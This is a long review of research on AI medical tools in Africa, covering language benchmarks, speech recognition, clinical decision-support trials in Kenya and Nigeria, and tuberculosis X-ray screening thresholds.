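*AfriMed-QA* (2024) was the first large test of language models on African medical questions. It has 15,000 questions from more than 60 medical schools in 16 countries, covering 32 specialties. The 30 models tested did clearly worse on its multiple-choice questions than on questions from the American medical licensing exam, and their results varied by specialty and place. Models built for medicine did worse than general ones, and models small enough to run on cheap devices had difficulty reaching a passing score.

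All the questions are in English, so the lower scores don't measure how well the models work in African languages. The scores may be lower because the African questions cover unfamiliar diseases and practices, or because those questions are simply harder. Developers have since replaced the models tested.

### Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Hausa

*HealMed* (2026) translated 1,000 medical questions and exercises from existing tests into eight other languages, including Swahili and Zulu. Their content has little to do with Africa. Two medical experts checked every translation. The study then tested 14 models on 600 of the items, which were either multiple-choice questions or exercises in judging whether one medical statement followed from another. Average accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower in Swahili than in English, and 28.9 points lower in Zulu.

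These averages combine models that do nearly as well in Zulu as in English with models that barely work in Zulu. The table gives six models' average scores on the 300 multiple-choice questions, calculated from the study's detailed results. The first three are commercial models that run in data centres, and anyone can download the other three.

| Model | English | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|
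| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 87% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67% | 58% | 46% |
| MedGemma 27B | 80% | 59% | 33% |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 83% | 66% | 28% |

MedGemma is a version of Gemma that Google trained further on medicine. It beat ordinary Gemma by 13 points in English, roughly matched it in Swahili, and scored 13 points lower in Zulu. A developer who tested only in English would have chosen the worse model for Zulu speakers.

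The three commercial models were recent in August 2026, but each company has already released a successor. The successors are probably better overall but may not be better in Zulu, since Claude Opus 4.8 had the best English score of the three and the worst Zulu score.

In the same study, ten models also answered 400 open questions in each language. GPT-5.4 scored 4.35 out of 5 across Thai, Swahili and Zulu, slightly above its 4.31 across English and five other widely used languages. But across all ten models, 47% of answers in Swahili and 60% in Zulu scored below 3, compared with 10% in English. Many used the wrong medical terms, and some were partly or wholly in another language. An AI model graded the answers, and doctors checked its marks in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. It agreed poorly with the doctors in Japanese, so the marks for Swahili and Zulu are less certain than the multiple-choice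 results.

For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions in four Rwandan districts from 101 community health workers, who might actually need an AI tool. Experts scored the answers that five models and local clinicians gave to about 500 of the questions. Gemini 2 Flash and GPT-4o, both since replaced, averaged about 4.5 out of 5. In Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, four of the models scored 0.15 points lower than in English but still higher than the clinicians, whose answers were shorter. The fifth, a medical model called Meditron, produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda.

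The experts scored different questions in the two languages, so part of the 0.15-point difference could come from the questions. The models also had an easier task than they would in a village. The workers had training in how to describe a case, nurses threw out about a fifth of the questions as incomplete or unclear, and linguists corrected the transcripts. A model's answer cost about a quarter more in Kinyarwanda than in English, because the software splits Kinyarwanda words into more pieces and companies charge by the piece. The difference hardly matters when an answer costs less than half a US cent.

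In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) tested health topics important in Africa and an African language together. They wrote 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and Hausa. Tens of millions of people speak Hausa in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop treatment. The standard course lasts six months, and stopping early is a major cause of drug resistance.

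Two Hausa speakers scored 128 answers against Nigeria's treatment guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one. Five small models that can run offline on an ordinary computer averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. A leading Gemini model, which needs an internet connection, scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa. The second scorer gave the small models a higher Hausa average, 0.18, but still rated them far below Gemini. Between 25% and 38% of the small models' Hausa answers were harmful, depending on how the researchers classified unintelligible replies to emergencies. One small model answered many of the Hausa questions in Swahili, an unrelated language.

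The study is small, and developers have since released newer versions of several of the models. But it points to a serious equity problem, because offline software depends on small models like these. A Hausa speaker in Kano with a good connection could get advice from Gemini, while one in a remote village using an offline tool might get a confident but wrong answer. Until small models improve, a health ministry could limit offline tools in Hausa to fixed messages that a clinician has checked.

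Tests still cover very few African languages. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) compared 56 models and included Wolof, Yoruba, Swahili and Zulu. With Kinyarwanda and Hausa, that makes six of the continent's more than 2,000 languages. All six have millions of speakers, and models probably do worse in languages with less written text.

### Speech recognition

People who can't read need a tool that understands speech. If the software transcribes a patient's words incorrectly, even an excellent language model will answer the wrong question. Researchers usually measure speech recognition by the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said.

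Speech recognition systems make many mistakes even in English when the speaker has an African accent and is talking about medicine. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) found that most systems had average word error rates above 40% on medical speech, or more than eight mistakes in every 20 words. Sahara V2, which the company Intron tuned to African speech, had a rate of 15%, or three mistakes in every 20 words. Two general AI models had rates above 80%, although such models do well on clear recordings of standard English.

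Word error rates can make speech recognition look worse than it is in some languages. In Yoruba, the same letters can mean "husband", "hoe" or "vehicle" depending on the pitch of each syllable, and one wrong tone makes the whole word count as an error. Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026), in *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, reported a word error rate of 79% for Yoruba, although only 31% of the characters were wrong. A language model might work out some of the intended words from context. That would be much harder in Uneme, an endangered language missing from the software's training data, because nearly every word and 46% of the characters were wrong.

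Clinics are also noisy, and people mix languages. In Kenyan secondary schools, counselling sessions switch between English, Swahili and the slang Sheng. *Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models* describes a tool that transcribes these sessions and drafts feedback on the counsellors. Supervisors can correct the drafts because they know the counsellors and the pupils.

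*AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) presents a test built from unscripted recordings on ten subjects, including health. The test also checks numbers and names separately, which is useful because mishearing "fifteen" as "fifty" could change a dose. All three researchers work for Intron, which sells speech software, so independent tests would be valuable.

### The Ugandan helpline project

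The AI Lab at Makerere University in Uganda is using recorded calls to Butabika, a psychiatric hospital in Kampala, to teach models how people talk about mental illness, according to The Guardian's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* (2026). The lab also has a partner hospital in Tanzania. After removing details that identify callers, it uses AI to find out how speakers of Luganda, Swahili and other languages describe conditions such as depression and psychosis. Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende, the lab's scientific head, said callers may not use the word "depression" because some local languages have no word for it. Software that searched for a translation would miss these callers.

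Butabika Hospital (2025) launched what it calls an AI call centre in August 2025. But in January 2026, Nakatumba-Nabende said the software could eventually detect risk by flagging calls that suggest depression or suicidal thoughts, so that staff can call back. A therapy chatbot is a more distant goal. *Between the hype and harm* makes the stronger claim that the models were reported to identify people at risk. Neither the hospital's announcement nor The Guardian gives figures for how many at-risk callers the software recognises or misses.

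Research on Swahili suggests that detecting traits such as anxiety from what people write is hard. *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025) tested models on this task. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, a model built for African languages scored 0.585 for anxiety, compared with 0.723 for an earlier English model. The English and Swahili texts were different, so the comparison is rough, and current language models are much larger than either of these.

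Even a well-translated English service might not answer the questions that speakers of another language have. *Assessing the Usage and Usability of a Mental Health Advice Telephone Service* found that Luganda-speaking callers in Uganda mostly wanted to know what mental illnesses are and what causes them, while English-speaking callers were more interested in diagnosis, treatment and referral. Recordings of real calls would show this difference, but they leave out people who have no phone or are too afraid to call.

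### Gaps that need local data

Better models are already closing much of the gap in written medical tests, at least in widely spoken languages and for people who are online. Once a model is good enough at Zulu, much of what it learned in English carries over, so it can answer medical questions in Zulu without needing Zulu medical textbooks.

But even with a better model, someone has to collect local information, such as how many people in a district have malaria this month and which drugs the clinic has left. Using that information doesn't always require retraining the model, since a clinic can give a capable model the national guidelines and its own stock list along with each question. Speech is harder because software can't learn the sounds of a language with hardly any recordings.

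Tools also need local testing, even if they need no local training. Bilal Mateen of PATH told The Guardian that South Africa cares whether a tool works well in Zulu, but he doubted the US Food and Drug Administration had ever considered the question.

There is hardly any evidence on whether AI for hearing care works as well in African languages and populations. Companies and researchers are developing AI to interpret hearing tests and to filter noise in hearing aids. *Artificial intelligence and hearing health* (Khoza-Shangase, 2026) reviewed 33 articles on AI and bias relevant to hearing care. None contained hearing tests or speech recordings from African patients. Only six examined bias in hearing care using real or simulated data, and the articles about Africa were all conceptual.

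Developers train speech filters almost entirely on English, Mandarin and other European languages, so a hearing aid might handle the clicks of Xhosa or Zulu badly. Khoza-Shangase also expects worse results in African tonal languages, but Mandarin is tonal too, so tone alone may not be the obstacle. The review's abstract lists misclassified hearing loss and poorly adjusted hearing aids as effects of bias, but according to its main text, these effects are only inferred for African users.

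None of the reviewed studies checked whether the tools work equally well for Africans. Khoza-Shangase suggests testing such tools at two or more sites in low- and middle-income countries, and in at least three language families, before health systems adopt them widely. Researchers would need to report the results separately for each language, because a hearing aid could perform well on average and still fail in one of them.

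## Whether AI advice improves the care health workers give

A model that answers medical questions correctly may still not improve care. A health worker has to record the right details, notice the advice and act on it, and the patient has to be someone better treatment would help. AI can make up for a shortage of doctors only if all of this happens in ordinary clinics. The most thorough tests so far took place at Penda Health clinics in Kenya and at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria.

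### The Penda Health trial

AI Consult, the decision-support tool described earlier, checks a clinical officer's notes as she completes each part, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or prescription. It sends the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The officer sees a green tick if the model finds no problem, a yellow bell if it finds a moderate one, and a red warning if it finds a serious one, such as missing vital signs. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the officer must acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but can then leave the plan unchanged.

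Agweyu and colleagues tested the tool in a randomised trial between April and July 2025. They assigned 52 clinical officers to work with it and 51 to work without it. They randomised officers instead of patients because an officer who used the tool with one patient might apply what she had learned to the next patient, whom she was meant to treat without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics.

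Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if a patient came back with the same problem unresolved, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two Kenyan family doctors, from a panel of six, judged each possible failure. Neither the doctors nor the callers knew whether the patient's officer had used AI.

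Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimated risk of failure was roughly 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77). But the 95% interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.55 to 1.08. That range includes 1, meaning no effect, so the trial did not show that AI prevents treatment failures.

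The trial also did not rule out a benefit from AI. The interval runs from a 45% cut in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which the interval just excludes. A second analysis estimated 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The group without AI had 20 failures per 1,000, so a halving would fall within that range and is unlikely but not impossible. If the true benefit were 5 per 1,000, the tool would prevent one failure for every 200 patients.

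Deaths and hospital admissions would be a more convincing measure, but they are rare in primary care. The trial recorded 6 deaths and 27 admissions, and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the most likely reason is that the two groups had a different mix of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of patients in the AI group and 9% in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If failures were more common at clinics such as Zimmerman, for example because sicker people went there, the raw comparison would make AI look worse than it was.

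The table shows how this could happen in a hypothetical trial with two clinics, where AI prevents a quarter of the failures at each.

| Hypothetical trial | Patients without AI | Failures without AI | Patients with AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 2,000 | 80 (4%) | 4,000 | 120 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4,000 | 40 (1%) | 2,000 | 15 (0.75%) |
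| Both clinics | 6,000 | 120 (2.0%) | 6,000 | 135 (2.25%) |

AI helps at both clinics, but the overall failure rate is higher with AI because most of the patients treated with AI were at the clinic with sicker people. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

Differences between officers may matter too. The adjusted analysis gives less weight to each additional patient of the same officer, so one busy officer with many failures has less effect on it than on the raw rate. The adjusted result is therefore the better guide, but a few patients could have shifted either figure, because the trial recorded only 196 failures among 103 officers, an average of fewer than two each.

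The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls the estimates for small clinics towards the overall average.

### Better notes and unheeded warnings

AI had a much clearer effect on what officers wrote. Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with AI for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

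Some of the improvement in the notes may not reflect better care, however, because officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record. The trial found no clear improvement in antibiotic or malaria prescribing, in the diagnosis or treatment of high blood pressure, or in the care of malnourished children.

Officers often followed good advice only partly or not at all. The experts examined 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice clinically justified in only 28% of cases.

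Some of this reluctance is understandable. In a survey by Korom and colleagues, one officer complained that the tool showed red when she prescribed an injection, even though she had written that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. An officer who has seen several such warnings may pay less attention to the next one, which could be about a dangerous drug.

### What the tool cost and saved

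The model cost about 4 cents per patient and, after adjustment, antibiotic spending was 15 cents lower per patient with AI. If both figures are right, the tool saved about 11 cents per patient, or about $2,200 a year at a clinic with 20,000 annual visits.

The saving is less certain than the cost. Its 95% interval runs from 4 to 25 cents, and the low end would only just cover the model's fees of 4 cents, which don't include any other costs. Agweyu and colleagues calculated the saving after the trial and compared several types of medicine without correcting for the number of comparisons, which makes a chance result more likely. The saving also isn't evidence that officers prescribed antibiotics more sensibly. Among patients with fever, correct use of antibiotics did not differ significantly between the groups, so officers may have just chosen cheaper drugs.

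AI advice may also lengthen consultations. In the trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, but an earlier study at Penda found a median of 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without. If consultations slowed as much as in the earlier study, an officer who spends the whole day in them would see about a fifth fewer patients, which would be a serious loss in a clinic with a long queue.

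### The earlier studies at Penda

That earlier study, by Korom and colleagues, covered nearly 40,000 visits at 15 Penda clinics and ended four days before the trial began. Penda gave the tool to about half of its officers, chosen at random within each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used AI.

In one study, health workers made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI. The study's other figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%, so the tool prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14.

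Patients did not report a clear benefit. In follow-up calls about a week after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. Only about 39% of patients answered the call. Doctors found errors in half of the treatment plans, yet 96% of the patients who answered felt better, probably because many common illnesses pass regardless of treatment. Preventing an error changes the outcome only for the few patients whose recovery depends on the treatment.

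Patients can also approve of bad care, such as antibiotics they did not need for a cold. Patients who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek further care elsewhere (8%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12%).

OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyse it and chose the doctors who rated the notes. Those doctors often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Ratings by OpenAI's own models showed a larger drop in treatment errors, of 19% to 22%, but these ratings may be biased towards notes that another OpenAI model helped to improve.

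Penda had to work hard to get officers to use the advice. The software recorded red warnings for all officers but showed them only to those with the tool. In the first month, officers with the tool left a warning unresolved in almost as many visits as officers without it. Treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then made the software faster, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and showed officers how they ranked against their peers. Unresolved warnings fell to 20% of visits with the tool and stayed at 40% without it. The trial added no such incentives, which may be one reason its officers left so much advice unused.

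Officers also learned from the tool. Among those who had it, the share of visits that set off a red warning at the first check fell from 45% to 35%. This learning could have caused the later trial to underestimate the tool's benefit, because some officers in the comparison group may have used AI Consult in the weeks before and remembered what it taught them.

The first version of Penda's AI tool, introduced in February 2024, worked only when an officer clicked a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Officers mostly clicked the button when a case seemed difficult. The later version checks every visit automatically, because officers who are wrong but confident don't ask for help.

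The first version could also do harm. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from mid-2024 in which an officer had used this version. They judged the model's advice potentially harmful in 8% of visits, most often because it suggested an unsuitable medicine. The model also misread some local abbreviations, in one case taking "FGC", which the officer had used for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision.

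Of the 115 pieces of harmful advice, 67 (58%) appeared at least partly in the officers' final notes. The officers' own first notes contained a safety risk in 547 visits, and the tool helped remove or reduce it in 118 of them (22%). Officers therefore seemed more likely to accept bad advice than good. Part of this difference may come from how the reviewers counted. In many of the cases they rated most serious, the model had endorsed a mistake the officer had already made. Such advice counted as accepted if the officer left the notes unchanged, while good advice counted only if the officer changed them.

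A follow-up found that none of the harmful advice had injured a patient. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the tool made care safer or more dangerous overall.

### The evaluation in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 community health extension workers with doctors who saw the same patients at two private clinics in Kano between January and May 2025. Such workers have three years of training and are often the only staff at rural Nigerian clinics.

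Each of the 660 patients first saw a health worker, who wrote down a diagnosis, any tests to order and a treatment plan. An LLM commented on the plan, and the worker wrote a revised version. A doctor then did a new examination and treated the patient without using either plan. Research staff also offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection to patients with matching symptoms. The doctor then rated the worker's two plans without being told which was the revised one.

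In response to the AI advice, the health workers changed the prescription for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. They said the advice had improved care in 95% of cases.

The doctors saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and AI reduced this by about 1 percentage point, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They considered the original plan less harmful for 26% of patients and the revised plan less harmful for 29%. AI slightly reduced how often workers left out a medicine the patient needed, from 38% of plans to 36%, but it also led them to order more tests that the doctors considered useless.

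The laboratory results were no more encouraging. With AI, workers ordered 27 more anaemia tests and 15 more urine tests, and the extra tests of each type found one additional case. Workers also ordered about 30 fewer malaria tests. That was mostly sensible in the dry season, when malaria is rare, but one of the cancelled tests would have been positive. The model's advice for that patient was to confirm a positive test before giving malaria drugs, but the worker cancelled the test and still prescribed the drugs.

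The model made nearly four suggestions per patient. About 53% of them would have brought the worker's plan closer to the doctor's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, so workers were only slightly better than chance at picking out good advice. This is a problem for any tool that relies on the worker to catch the model's mistakes.

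Poor notes partly explain the bad advice. When the researchers gave the model the doctor's description of the symptoms instead of the worker's, its suggestions about tests improved. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the doctor's.

For 66% of patients, the doctor prescribed something missing from the worker's original plan. AI reduced this share by only 1.4 percentage points, so it did not come close to replacing a doctor here. In a large randomised trial by Okeke, which Abaluck and colleagues cite, sending one more doctor to a public clinic in Nigeria significantly improved the quality of care and patients' health.

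### Why the choice of judge changed the answer

Abaluck and colleagues also asked three academic doctors in Kano to rate the plans for 59 of the patients from the written records. Two of the doctors rated each patient's plans, again without knowing which had been revised with AI. They clearly preferred the revised plans.

| Share of plans with the problem, for the same 59 patients | Academic doctors, without AI | Academic doctors, with AI | On-site doctors, without AI | On-site doctors, with AI |
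|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 63% | 48% | 93% | 90% |
| Risk of short-term harm | 50% | 38% | 91% | 86% |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20% | 12% | 47% | 41% |

All three improvements were statistically significant in the academic doctors' ratings, but none was in the on-site doctors' ratings. The researchers had picked these 59 patients because the on-site doctors had rated the original plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently, so the percentages don't apply to patients in general. But both groups of doctors rated the same plans, so differences between patients can't explain why they disagreed.

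Much of the disagreement was about high blood pressure. Suppose a woman comes in with a painful knee and her blood pressure is 163 over 107. The model's advice is to measure it again and treat it if it is still high. An academic doctor reading the record sees a danger of stroke that only the second plan addressed. The doctor in the clinic may think that the woman came about her knee and is unlikely to buy blood pressure tablets every month for the rest of her life.

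Either doctor could be right. Untreated high blood pressure kills people, usually years later, but a prescription won't prevent those deaths if patients soon stop taking the medicine. The researchers had told the model that high blood pressure was a low priority at these clinics unless the patient showed signs of severe heart disease. Only a study that followed patients for years could show whose judgement was better. The 14 days of the Penda trial were also far too short for that.

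A reviewer who judges care from written notes can check whether the plan fits the recorded symptoms, but not whether the worker forgot to ask about an important one. A model that makes the notes more complete and consistent will improve the reviewer's opinion of the care, even if the worker and the model both missed the real problem.

The on-site doctors were also imperfect judges. Of the 49 adults whose blood tests showed anaemia, 4 would have been tested under the workers' original plans, 5 under the revised plans and 4 under the doctors' own plans, so plans could have matched the doctors' exactly and still missed most cases. The doctors do not seem to have been prejudiced against AI, since they rated plans higher when they believed AI had helped write them.

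The pattern in Kenya was similar. Doctors who read the notes found a clear benefit, but patients' recovery differed little. Better notes can still be useful, for instance because the next clinician can see what the last one did. But a health ministry that buys a tool because it improves notes should not assume that fewer patients will fall seriously ill.

### Community health workers in Rwanda and Uganda

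Community health workers have much less training than the workers in Kenya and Kano, so they may have more to gain from advice. Those in Rwanda follow a fixed decision tree. By December 2024, 1,500 of them had it as a phone app, according to *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, the plan for a study of whether LLMs could help these workers. A decision tree is predictable, but it can't help with symptoms it doesn't include.

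In the Rwandan test described earlier, in which models answered community health workers' questions better than local clinicians did, the judges again saw only text, and no patient received treatment based on the answers. Rutunda and colleagues suspect that the judges preferred the models' long, structured answers. The Rwandan general practitioners scored 4.0 out of 5 for leaving out irrelevant material, but only 3.4 for including everything important. A complete answer is valuable if the worker reads and understands it, but a worker treating a feverish child may do better with three clear lines.

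An answer cost $5.43 from a general practitioner, $3.80 from a nurse and less than half a cent from a model, though the researchers say that consulting fees probably inflated the two human figures. Checking the models' answers would cost far more than producing them. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. If each asked one question per working day, having experts check every answer would cost more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what the study paid its experts. A ministry would have to limit expert checks to a small sample or use software to check the answers.

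A pilot project in four Ugandan districts used AI to help track illnesses that cause fever. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* that the AI's assessments agreed closely with those of Village Health Teams, the country's volunteer community health workers. This suggests that the software can do part of the volunteers' work roughly as they do, which could help spot outbreaks, but it does not show that the assessments are correct.

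Software can improve on a health worker's decisions only by disagreeing with some of them, so very high agreement leaves little room for improvement. Suppose a volunteer decides which of 100 people with fever should go to a clinic, and she is right about 70 of them. Software that agrees with her in 90 cases could be right about as few as 60 people or as many as 80, depending on who is wrong in the 10 cases where they differ. If it agreed with her every time, it would make all of her mistakes and be right about 70.

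Agreement can also be high simply because the volunteer sends few people to a clinic. If she sends only 5 out of 100, software that never sends anyone will match her decisions 95% of the time but miss all 5 people she thought were in danger. A better test would compare both her decisions and the software's with laboratory results or with what happened to the patients.

### Newer models and rural public clinics

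Better models are now available than any used in these studies. Penda used GPT-4o, and the Kano study ended in May 2025. Research on health workers still lags well behind the technology. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, November 2026) is a Nigerian evaluation of ChatGPT-3.5, which dates from 2022.

A better model would probably help more in Kano than at Penda. In Kano, a third of the suggestions moved the worker's plan away from the doctor's, so a lot of the advice was questionable and could be improved. At Penda, the experts already considered 92% of the red warnings appropriate, but officers fully followed only a fifth of them. The larger problem there is getting officers to use good advice, and a more accurate model would solve it only if they came to trust the model more.

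The type of clinic may matter as much as the model. Penda's clinics and those in Kano are private and urban, with electronic records and laboratory services. Penda also audits its officers' work regularly. Before it used any LLM, Penda had introduced simple rule-based reminders and other quality measures. Within a year, the share of care that followed national guidelines rose from 40%, the national level, to more than 90%. There was no comparison group, but a rise that large suggests many clinics could improve a great deal with cheaper, simpler software or better supervision.

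AI might therefore achieve more in a rural public clinic, where care is often worse and a health worker has nobody to ask. If 8% of patients there had a treatment failure and AI reduced the odds by the Penda trial's best estimate, it would prevent about 17 failures per 1,000 patients instead of 5. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025), in *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, note that the workers in Kano were better trained than average and knew nobody would carry out their plans. Workers with less training may make more of the simple mistakes that a model can catch.

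But AI might also achieve less in public clinics. The model can only respond to what the worker types, and many public clinics keep their records on paper. A warning to test for anaemia doesn't help if the clinic has no working test, and a nurse working alone with 80 people waiting may not have time to read it. Public clinics would need someone to do the coaching that Penda's managers did. In the safety study at Penda, Agweyu and colleagues point out that officers could act on the model's advice because the clinics had medicines, laboratories and regular training. A trial in rural public clinics would have to be larger than Penda's to detect a modest benefit, and larger still to compare richer and poorer patients.

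## Whether faster diagnosis leads to treatment

Software can read a chest X-ray or a photograph of the eye within minutes, but patients benefit only if the result leads to treatment. Programmes lose patients at every step from screening through confirmation to treatment, a sequence health researchers call the care cascade.

### Where patients drop out

Suppose a mobile clinic screens 10,000 people for a disease that 1% of them have. Its software flags 90% of the people who have the disease and wrongly flags 20% of those who don't, which comes to 90 sick people and 1,980 healthy ones. Staff ask all 2,070 to go to a hospital for a second test, which is always accurate. Of those flagged, 60% go, and 80% of the patients with a confirmed diagnosis start treatment.

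| Step | Sick people who get past it | Sick people lost |
|---|---|---|
| Software reads the image | 90 | 10 |
| Patient reaches the confirming test | 54 | 36 |
| Patient starts treatment | 43 | 11 |

Only about 43 of the 100 sick people get treatment. Another 36 drop out at the trip to the hospital, more than at the other two steps combined. Distance and cost matter most at this step, because people have to pay a fare and give up a day's work before they know whether they are ill. Of the 1,242 people who make the trip, 1,188 are healthy.

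Better software would help only a little. If it detected every sick person, 48 people would get treatment instead of 43. The same number would get treatment if 67% of flagged people reached the hospital instead of 60%. If the mobile clinic could do the second test on the spot for everyone it flagged, 72 would get treatment.

The trip to the hospital can also create a gap in treatment between groups, even if the software is equally accurate for both. Suppose that 80% of flagged townspeople reach the hospital but only 40% of flagged villagers do. Then 58% of sick townspeople and 29% of sick villagers get treatment. If the software caught every case, these figures would rise to 64% and 32%. The gap would grow from 29 points to 32, and townspeople would still be twice as likely to be treated. With testing on the spot, 72% of sick people in both groups would get treatment.

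### How software scores a chest X-ray

Laboratories confirm tuberculosis by finding the bacterium in sputum, the mucus a patient coughs up, but testing everyone's sputum is expensive. So screening programmes often use X-rays to decide whom to test. WHO has endorsed software for reading these X-rays in people aged 15 and over, according to *Scanned* (Min, Halton and colleagues, 2025).

In *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*, Fehr, Konigorski and colleagues (2021) tested CAD4TB, a commercial Dutch program that reads chest X-rays, in rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa. Version 5 outlines the lungs, then analyses features such as their shape and symmetry. It gives a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning that the lungs look more abnormal and tuberculosis is more likely. Staff ask for sputum from anyone who scores at or above a chosen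 threshold.

The researchers used the software in a free health survey called Vukuzazi, which sent vans around uMkhanyakude district. Solar panels on a truck powered the X-ray machine. The software scored each image within a minute and without an internet connection, so staff could collect sputum before the person went home.

The researchers first set the threshold at 60, because studies of clinic patients suggested that this would catch more than 80% of tuberculosis cases. But among the first 1,090 people, it flagged only 54 of the 198 X-rays that a radiologist later judged abnormal. The researchers had to visit the other people with abnormal X-rays at home to ask for sputum, and never reached some of them. They then lowered the threshold to 25.

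In the survey's first year, 9,914 people had an X-ray and 99 of them (1.0%) had laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. Seventy-nine of the 99 reported no cough, fever, night sweats or weight loss, so testing only people with symptoms would have missed them. About a third of the confirmed patients scored below 60, and the original threshold would have missed most of these.

The low threshold meant asking 60% of participants for sputum, which few health ministries could afford. At a threshold of 47, a newer version of the software, which uses neural networks, would have sent 24% of participants for testing and caught 82 of the 99 cases. The radiologist, who had more than 35 years of experience, would have sent 20% and caught 80. If the software's threshold had been one point higher, at 48, it would have missed six more patients.

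These results are probably too favourable to both the software and the radiologist. The researchers did not collect sputum from 3,772 people who scored below 25 and had no symptoms, so any tuberculosis among them does not count as missed.

*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) measured the trade-off on a larger scale in Uganda. The study screened 52,835 people with portable X-ray machines and a different program, qXR, which gives scores from 0 to 1. At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, the software caught an estimated 79% of tuberculosis cases and cleared 95% of people without the disease. At 0.1, it caught 90% and cleared 84%.

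In the hypothetical group of 10,000, the lower threshold would find 11 more of the 100 patients but flag about 1,100 more healthy people. A health ministry would pay for roughly 100 extra tests for each extra patient found. The 90% figure also assumes that 0.1% of the people who scored below 0.1 had tuberculosis. If 0.3% did, the software caught only about 75% of cases at that threshold.

The same score can also indicate a different likelihood of tuberculosis depending on a person's age and sex. In the Ugandan study, tuberculosis was four times as common among men as among women, and older people more often had other lung damage. As a result, a man under 40 with a score of 0.47 was about as likely to have tuberculosis as a woman of 40 or over with a score of 0.89. Sung and colleagues found that separate thresholds by age and sex would catch 76.9% of cases, compared with 75.0% for a single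 threshold that flagged the same number of healthy people.

Some patients would be worse off despite this small average gain. For example, an older woman with tuberculosis and a score of 0.7 would go home without a test, although the single threshold of 0.65 would have flagged her.

### HIV and earlier tuberculosis

People with both tuberculosis and HIV may have fewer of the lung cavities that software and radiologists look for on X-rays. In KwaZulu-Natal, where 30% of participants had HIV, Fehr and colleagues found no significant difference in the software's accuracy between people with and without HIV. This may be because most of those with HIV were taking drugs that help the immune system recover. The software could be less accurate where fewer people get these drugs.

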